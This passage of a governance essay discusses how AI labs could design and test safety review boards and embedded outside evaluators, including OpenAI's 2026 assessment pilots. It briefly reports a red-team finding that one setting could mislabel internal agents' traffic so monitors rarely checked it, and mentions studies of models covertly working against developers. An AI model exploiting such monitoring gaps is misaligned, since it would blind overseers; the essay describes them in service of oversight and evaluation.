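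Schuett and colleagues argued that most of a board's value depends on its members and their willingness and ability to pursue its mission. They supported this with reasoning and with cases such as Google's short-lived council, but they didn't compare the decisions of different boards. They thought the right design would depend on the company, so they didn't recommend a single one.

Schuett and colleagues' discussion of binding verdicts bears on the fourth premise. A company can sign a contract to follow its board's decisions, but if it breaks the contract, it normally has to pay compensation rather than comply. A special class of shares gives the board rights it can enforce. Schuett and colleagues also warned that setting a quorum or majority too high could bias a board toward inaction. Whether that bias would be dangerous on a safety board depends on whether releases go ahead unless the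 board blocks them.

A later proposal, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), covers models that a company uses internally. A team of technical and governance staff would report on the risks, and an independent board would make the final decision. In one version, the company would appoint a board of outside experts. That design satisfies the fourth premise but still lets the company pick people who are unlikely to refuse approval.

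### Choosing and protecting members

Adding an outside expert is among the best-supported changes a company could make to its safety body, although the evidence comes mainly from courts and nobody has tested the change on a safety body. The expert's fee is a minor cost. The company also has to trust her with its secrets, and other organizations lose some of her time, as the US government did when Christiano withdrew from its model evaluations.

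The evidence for lay seats is weaker. Lay members of IRBs concentrate on consent forms, and the closest equivalent at an AI company is what it tells users and the public about a model's risks. Lay members could review that well and argue about whether people outside the company should have to bear a risk, but they would struggle with a report on cyberattack tests. They would need training. They would also need summaries written by someone outside the product team, because lay members reviewing animal experiments in Sweden have received summaries that left out the harm to the animals.

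The argument for a minimum number of outsiders is mostly arithmetic, and raising the share of lay members in Sweden seems to have changed little. The pool of outsiders is also small. A company that can find only one good outsider probably shouldn't fill a second seat just to meet a quota.

No study seems to compare the same members with and without protection from dismissal. But protected terms would have made it much harder for Kennedy to replace ACIP's members. Schuett and colleagues would allow a company to remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never because of how that member decided. A single long term without reappointment would go further, since the member couldn't earn another term by being agreeable. The drawback is that the company may be stuck for years with someone who turns out to be lazy or careless.

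Members may also be thinking about their next job. Charnock and colleagues note that certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for safety bodies would put off some candidates, which is a real drawback when there are so few.

### Changing how the board works

A company could assign one board member to look for reasons not to release each model, which would take little besides that member's time. Chairs and primary reviewers do most of the talking on IRBs, so giving a member this role should at least get the objections heard. But the IRB studies didn't test assigned critics, and colleagues who know that somebody has to object may not take the objection seriously. The job should therefore go to a member with real doubts, if the board has one.

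The evidence is better for having members write down their opinions before they talk, because FDA committees disagreed more openly after they switched to simultaneous voting. Written opinions go further than simultaneous voting because they record what members think before the first speaker can influence them. Writing them takes some of each member's time, and some members will then defend what they wrote instead of listening.

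The company's lawyers may dislike written opinions too. Charnock and colleagues mention a federal court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A court could likewise order an AI lab to hand over a memo warning that a model was unsafe.

The case for a veto also rests mostly on arithmetic, and a veto can stop many safe releases as well as dangerous ones. A power to delay is less disruptive. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 releases are dangerous, and the example board's outsider can order a month of extra tests on her own. She would delay 30 dangerous releases and 95 safe ones, but the safe ones would go out a month late, whereas a veto would block them. If the extra tests exposed half of the 30 dangers, the company would avoid 15 dangerous releases, and safe releases would be delayed by a total of about six months for each one avoided. There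 is some evidence that delay can be enough, since researchers dropped or revised every study that Chlebowski's hospital board deferred.

Publishing dissents has the weakest evidence behind it of these measures. Recorded dissents didn't stop animal experiments in Sweden, and the resignations at Axon weren't the only pressure on the company. Publication could make dissent rarer if members dislike public conflict with their colleagues. It could also reveal secrets, but Charnock and colleagues suggest a rule for outside assessors' reports that would work for dissents. Under that rule, the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the writer could say whether the cuts affect the conclusions.

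### Seats and access

A company can also give outsiders access without giving them board seats. Charnock and colleagues, including Reuel from the 2023 paper, propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. The evaluators would stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

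METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's traffic, making the monitors much less likely to check it. METR also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within a day. A board member with a vote but no such access would almost certainly have missed both problems.

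Evaluators inside a company can also find problems earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during development. Apollo, an AI safety organization, does embedded evaluation and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the break-in supports it. A safety body that meets only to approve public releases would also have met too late to catch it.

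In November 2026, OpenAI announced pilots with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes all four.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
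| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

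Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

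Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

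Many of these complaints would apply equally to an outsider with a seat. OpenAI chose the assessors and decides what they see, just as its leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group. It has also tried to influence how they work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published principles for outside assessors in September, including that OpenAI should get time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it could also hold back bad news until after a launch.

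Assessors seem to have gained some freedom to publish. In 2025 OpenAI said it reviewed and approved what its outside assessors published. Transluce now has editorial control of its report. But OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which may be the ones outsiders most need to hear about.

Assessors who are given access to a lab can still be ignored, as any adviser can. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in decisions. One remedy that takes little effort is for the lab to answer every recommendation in writing. When outside assessors reviewed the retraining tests for OpenAI's open-weight models in 2025, OpenAI recorded which of their suggestions it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest.

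Another remedy is to send the findings to people who can act on them. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and can take complaints to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. A finding could then reach directors who can halt a release, so who those directors are would matter again.

Lawmakers have so far done more to require that AI labs give outsiders access than to require that they give outsiders seats on safety review boards. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

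### How a company could test its own board

The obvious experiment is to send each release, by lot, either to a board of insiders or to a board with an outsider. Suppose the first board would block 10 percent of releases and the second 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level, each board would need to review about this many releases:

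(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the verdicts vary by chance, and the last is the difference the company is trying to detect. Each of the two boards would need about 200 reviews, which would take 40 years at a company that made ten major releases a year. OpenAI manages risk at three stages (research, internal use and external release), and counting one review at each would cut the time to about 13 years, but three reviews of the same model aren't really separate tests.

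A company could instead give the same file to two panels that don't talk to each other. Neither panel would get easier cases, so the test could need fewer files. If the panel with the outsider were the only one to block 12 percent of all files, and the insiders were the only ones to block another 2 percent, about 110 files would be enough. The company could act on whichever verdict was stricter, so the experiment wouldn't make any release less safe. It could reach 110 files sooner by including smaller decisions, such as whether to give an AI agent new permissions. Some files should also go to two panels of insiders, to show how often similar panels disagree.

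Using past cases would be even quicker. Staff could remove the names and dates from old files and give them to new panels. The company would know what happened after some of those releases, so it could count the panels' mistakes, which IRB researchers have rarely been able to do, as well as their disagreements. Reviewers might recognize a famous incident, though, and they may be bolder when nothing depends on their answer. Planting flaws in the files, such as a test result that contradicts the summary, would help with the problem of recognition, because the company could compare how many flaws each panel found. But if ten panels of seven reviewed each file, the company would have to trust 70 people with it.

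The easiest test is to have every member vote privately before the discussion and again afterward. The two rounds would test the first two premises, that members differ and that their differences last through discussion. Differences would also show up much sooner in members' votes than in the board's verdicts. If outsiders vote to block 60 percent of disputed releases and insiders 20 percent, about 20 votes from each group would be enough to detect the gap. But the company would need votes from several outsiders to learn about outsiders in general, because 20 votes from one outsider show only how she votes.

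If her colleagues move toward her position between the two votes, she may have persuaded them, or they may all have noticed the same problem in the presentation. A second panel that saw the presentation without her would help distinguish these explanations.

Executives could also use records like these to see which members block the most releases, and a company that wanted a more lenient board could replace those members. An outside research group should therefore keep the individual votes, and executives should see only results combined across enough members to hide how each one voted.
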